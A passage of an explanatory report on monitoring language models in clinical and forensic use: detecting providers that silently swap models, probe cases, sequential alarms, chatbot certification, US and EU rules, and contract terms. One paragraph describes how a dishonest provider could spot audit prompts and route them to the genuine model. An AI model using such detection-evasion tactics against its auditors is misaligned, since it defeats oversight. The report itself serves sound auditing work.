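Suppose each check sends five prompts three times each, and two tokens are exactly tied on every prompt. An unchanged model would give the same token all three times on any one prompt a quarter of the time, but on all five prompts in only about one check in 1,000. A model that had lost all five ties would give the same token all three times on every prompt in every check. With one check a day, an alarm based on this pattern would be false about once every three years. Real ties are less even, so Chauvin and colleagues measured how far the answers had moved from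 the reference and counted only changes that lasted at least four days.

On small models they had deliberately altered, the method had an AUC of 0.9 for telling changed models from unchanged ones. Hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices would cost about $2.20 a year. At the same cost, the next-best text-only method had an AUC of 0.61. They also monitored 53 commercial endpoints (services that each offer a particular model) for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One provider's public changelog confirmed that it had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different one.

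A hospital may not be able to use this method on a leading model. Chauvin and colleagues searched for near-ties only on low-cost endpoints and found none on 22% of the 131 they tried. The method also failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, which made the first token invisible.

A provider can also send only some requests to a cheaper model, which is harder to detect. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test for open-weight models that another company hosts. The tester sends 200 different prompts and uses a local copy of the named model to calculate how unlikely each answer is. Honest providers use different settings, which tend to shift all the scores together, so the test first adjusts the temperature in its calculations to cancel that shift. If more answers are still very unlikely than honest settings would produce, another model probably wrote some of them.

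Across 26 endpoints that appeared to serve the advertised model, the test's false alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When a substitute model wrote 10% of the answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and settings. In one of the other three, the test never detected the substitute, which was the previous version of the same model. That version is an obvious choice for a provider that wants to save money without attracting attention.

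*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) also compares a provider's answers with those of a local copy of the model. An adapted version of its test did not detect 10% substitution in the *API-TAIL* experiments. But the earlier paper sensibly recommends using test prompts that look like ordinary traffic, because a dishonest provider could otherwise recognise them and send them to the right model.

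None of these tests shows whether a change is harmful, since a new version may make fewer errors. An alarm is a reason to rerun the clinical tests. They may still be needed without an alarm, because the prompt, library or patient mix may have changed even if the model hasn't.

### A monitoring routine

Little evidence shows which monitoring routine works best. Only five of the 21 sources that Heydari and Alavi reviewed were empirical studies, and those five tested models and technical fixes, not monitoring programmes. The routine below is therefore a proposal, with example numbers for the imaginary hospital that drafts 200,000 notes a year.

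Before launch, the hospital runs a *silent trial*, in which the product drafts notes from live consultations but clinicians don't see the drafts. Doctors write their own notes, and reviewers compare a random sample of the drafts with the transcripts. The hospital has about 3,800 consultations a week, so it could collect 3,000 drafts in a week, though spreading them over a month would cover more clinics and shifts. The trial tests the real software on real patients without exposing them to its errors. It can't show how doctors will respond to a bad draft, so the hospital still has to test its reviewers with planted errors. A forensic service can run a silent trial on open cases if it keeps the model's chronology sealed until the expert has finished.

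After launch, the hospital reruns a fixed set of probe cases every week and after every known change. The set might contain 200 transcripts with planted facts, so that a program can score the notes the model writes from them. The hospital should keep the set private, because a vendor could train a model on published cases. The staff who write the prompt should not use the set to improve the prompt.

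Because the cases stay the same, McNemar's test can compare each run with the one at launch. If 12 cases that used to pass now fail and 2 that used to fail now pass, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 1.3% of the time. But with a 5% threshold, weekly runs could produce two or three false alarms a year. The hospital should use a stricter threshold or confirm each alarm with a second run.

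Fixed cases can't reveal a change in the patients or a kind of error that nobody expected. Doctors therefore also compare 60 random drafts a week with their transcripts, plus extra drafts from small groups, weighted as described earlier. The hospital should keep both the draft and the signed note. If doctors start making fewer edits, the model may have improved or the doctors may have stopped checking, and only the random review can show which.

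Staff and patients also need an easy way to report errors, such as a button beside the note and a phone line with interpreters. Carers, advocates and lawyers should be able to report errors on behalf of people who can't. Reports can reveal new kinds of error, but they can't measure the error rate. The hospital should save the input, output and model version with each report so that it can try to reproduce the error. It should then turn each confirmed error into a new probe case.

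### An alarm after repeated errors

The hospital can't run an ordinary significance test on the random review every week, because each test is another chance for a false alarm. A *sequential test* accounts for repeated looks at the data. This example uses a form of the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. It compares the 0.1% severe error rate that the hospital accepts with the 1% rate that it wants to detect.

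A severe error is ten times as likely at the higher rate. A clean note is slightly less likely, by a factor of 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991. Multiplying these factors for all the notes checked so far shows how much better the 1% rate explains the results. Adding their base-10 logarithms is easier and gives a simple score:

score = number of severe errors − (number of clean notes)/254

The hospital raises the alarm when the score reaches 2, which means that the results are 100 times as likely if the true error rate is 1% as if it is 0.1%. If the true rate is 0.1% or lower, the chance that the score will ever reach 2 is at most 1%, however often the hospital checks it.

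| Note | Finding | Score |
|---:|---|---:|
| 70 | First severe error | 0.73 |
| 190 | Second severe error | 1.26 |
| 250 | Third severe error | 2.03 |

At 60 notes a week, the alarm comes in the fifth week. If the third error had not appeared until note 300, the score would have been only 1.83.

The score should restart from zero every quarter. Otherwise, after a year of 3,120 clean notes, the score would be about −12, and raising the alarm would take 15 errors in quick succession. With four restarts a year, the annual chance of a false alarm is at most about 4%.

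The test is slow when the sample is small. If the error rate rose to 1%, the score would reach 2 after an average of 330 to 490 checked notes, or about five to eight weeks. By then, the model would have put severe errors in 200 to 300 of the hospital's drafts. Checking 300 notes a week would cut the delay to less than two weeks. A forensic service with 2,000 reports a year would wait two to three months even if it checked every report, so it should rely more on its probe cases.

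The hospital should decide before launch which results will make it suspend the product and who can give the order. People who have come to depend on the product may find it hard to judge a new error impartially. The thresholds could look like this:

| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| The vendor announces a new version, or a change test raises an alarm | Rerun the probe cases within a day, and stay on the old version if possible |
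| A probe case marked as critical fails twice in a row | Suspend the task it tests |
| The sequential score reaches 1 | Double the weekly sample |
| The sequential score reaches 2 | Suspend drafting until reviewers find the cause |
| A severe error reaches a patient's record or a court | Correct it, tell those affected, and search recent documents for similar errors |

Suspension also has drawbacks, so the hospital needs a fallback that staff have practised, such as dictation. If all the errors come from interpreter consultations, it may be enough to stop using the model to draft those notes.

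### Certifying psychiatric chatbots in stages

Garcia and colleagues, who argued that a typical answer can harm an atypical patient, proposed in 2025 introducing psychiatric chatbots through *dynamic contextual certification*. Each certificate would cover a chatbot's safety for one use in one context, not its safety in general. For example, a certificate might cover exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy for patients with mild anxiety under close supervision.

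The proposal has four phases:

1. Clinicians try the chatbot in a low-risk setting, log the conversations and look for the point where its answers begin to conflict with the treatment.
2. They extend it to a neighbouring group, for example from patients with chronic depression to patients who also have anxiety. They test it again, because success with the first group may not carry over.
3. Wider use begins, but only for combinations of use and context that have already passed.
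4. Monitoring continues indefinitely. A substantial model update or a new group of patients triggers a new evaluation, and evidence of harm can lead to the withdrawal of a certificate.

One objection to a slow introduction is that it keeps help from people who have no therapist. Garcia and colleagues reply that many people may be at risk, since about 23% of Americans have some form of mental illness, and that early failures could damage trust in medicine. The 23% figure doesn't measure how many people would misread a chatbot's answers, and the proposal doesn't compare the harm from delay with the harm from early release.

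The proposal also doesn't specify how many conversations each phase needs, what failure rate should end a phase, or how to assess and repair a model after a failure. A deployer could fill part of this gap with the rule of three. If psychiatrists found no harmful answers in 300 independent conversations with patients in one group, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of harmful answers for that group would be about 1%. That result would provide very little evidence about a different group, such as patients with psychosis, even if the model and prompt were the same.

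### US rules on discrimination and medical software

Section 92.210 of Title 45 of the US Code of Federal Regulations prohibits discrimination on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through "patient care decision support tools" (eCFR, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities*, 2024). These include any tool, automated or not, that an organisation uses to support clinical decisions. The rule applies to health programmes that receive money from the Department of Health and Human Services, including most hospitals.

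Since 1 May 2025, these organisations have also had continuing duties to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any of the listed characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*, a guide by the law firm McDermott, notes that HHS has not specified how often to reassess a tool. It adds that software for scheduling, staffing or automated medical coding falls outside the definition.

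A language model that suggests treatments clearly supports clinical decisions, and it usually receives the patient's age and sex. It is less clear whether the rule covers a tool that only drafts notes, but doctors base later decisions on those notes, so a hospital would be wise to treat it as covered. The rule includes linguistic characteristics in national origin, so worse answers in Hausa could matter legally. Income, insurance and housing are not on the list, although some of the most consistent differences in the published audits concern homeless people and people with low incomes.

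Two later changes left the wording of section 92.210 intact but may affect how HHS enforces it. In October 2025, a federal court struck down parts of the wider rule that concerned gender identity. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) does not list section 92.210 among them and confirms that the other provisions remain in force.

On 23 July 2026, HHS ended liability for unintended racial disparities under Title VI, the civil rights law from which the health rule takes its ban on discrimination by race, colour and national origin. HHS will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination. It is therefore less certain whether a hospital would be liable if its model treated racial groups differently without anyone intending it. A hospital that measured such a gap and ignored it would probably be harder to defend than one that tried to fix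 it.

Rules on medical devices mainly bind the companies that make them, but they affect what a hospital can buy. Under US law, decision support software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals.
- It works with medical information about a patient or general medical information, such as guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to health professionals.
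- It lets them review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains these conditions in guidance that it revised in January 2026. The revision is more lenient towards software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. The guidance is not binding, but it shows how the FDA intends to apply the law.

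A chatbot that advises patients doesn't meet the third condition. The fourth is the hardest for language models to meet, because their explanations and citations can be unreliable. A hospital should ask the vendor in writing whether the product is a device and, if not, how it meets each condition. If the hospital builds its own tool on an API, it may have to answer these questions itself.

### Machine-generated evidence in US federal courts

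Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same standards to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert witness. It would exempt the output of simple scientific instruments.

The federal judiciary published the proposal for comment in August 2025, and the comment period ended in February 2026. The rule is not in force as of December 2026, and under the normal timetable it could not take effect before 1 December 2027. The committees can revise or drop it at any stage before then, so a forensic service should check its status before relying on the draft wording.

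The proposal would not change much for an expert who uses a model to prepare a report and then testifies, because Rule 702 already applies to that testimony. Either way, a court may ask how often the tool makes mistakes on similar cases. A service that has kept its prompts, probe results and model versions will be able to answer.

### The EU's duties for deployers

The EU's AI Act sets out duties for deployers of "high-risk" systems, but those duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, partly because technical standards were late. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

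The new start date depends on the kind of system. artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of *Article 26* gives 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include some in law enforcement, the courts and emergency triage. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The law firm Taylor Wessing confirms that these products include medical devices, and that the two dates were previously 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. Many tools that only draft notes may belong to neither group.

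Once the duties begin, deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. They must also keep logs for at least six months and inform people who are subject to AI-assisted decisions, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 26*. The text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya also requires deployers to ensure that any input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative.

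The same article sets a legal threshold for suspending use. If a deployer has reason to believe that a system presents a risk as the Act defines it, even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately. A hospital that sets its thresholds in advance will find it easier to show that it acted in time.

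The amendment also allows the Commission to limit some requirements for products that already meet equivalent safety laws. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, this can apply to Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, so it does not cover the deployers' duties in Article 26.

Another change lets deployers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, but only exceptionally, where strictly necessary and with safeguards. Without such data, a hospital could run counterfactual tests on invented patients but would struggle to compare real error rates between ethnic groups. The amendment also softened the duty to train staff. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, whereas before they had to ensure it.

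A hospital can take on the heavier duties of a provider without intending to. The Act defines a provider as an organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name. A hospital that builds a triage tool on a commercial API could fit this definition, and should get legal advice before launching the tool.

### What to obtain by contract

A deployer can't carry out most of this monitoring without the vendor's cooperation, so it should settle the terms before it signs.

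| Term | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| Version notices | 30 days' notice of any change to the model, system prompt, filters or hosting; the old version stays available during testing; same-day notice of emergency fixes |
| Logs | Input, output, exact version, settings and retrieved passages for every request, in a form the deployer can export |
| Test access | Permission to run probe cases through the live product and any new version; no training on the probe cases |
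| Incident reports | Prompt notice of serious errors, outages and security breaches, including relevant ones at other customers |

Vendors should give notice of changes to filters and system prompts as well as to the model, since these can change answers just as much. The contract also needs to require incident reports, because version notices would not have warned anyone about Anthropic's infrastructure faults, which were unplanned. If the vendor can return token probabilities, the deployer should ask for them, because they make changes easier to detect.

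Keeping logs for six months may satisfy the EU rule, but a forensic service may have to explain a report years later in an appeal. It should keep its own copies of the logs for as long as it keeps the case file. The contract should also let the deployer suspend the product without a penalty, because a hospital that has to pay for 200,000 notes a year whether it uses them or not has a reason to ignore alarms from its own monitoring.

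A small clinic may be unable to negotiate any of these terms. It could buy jointly with other clinics, or run an open-weight model on its own computers, where it controls the version and the logs. Its staff would then have to maintain the model and decide when to replace it.
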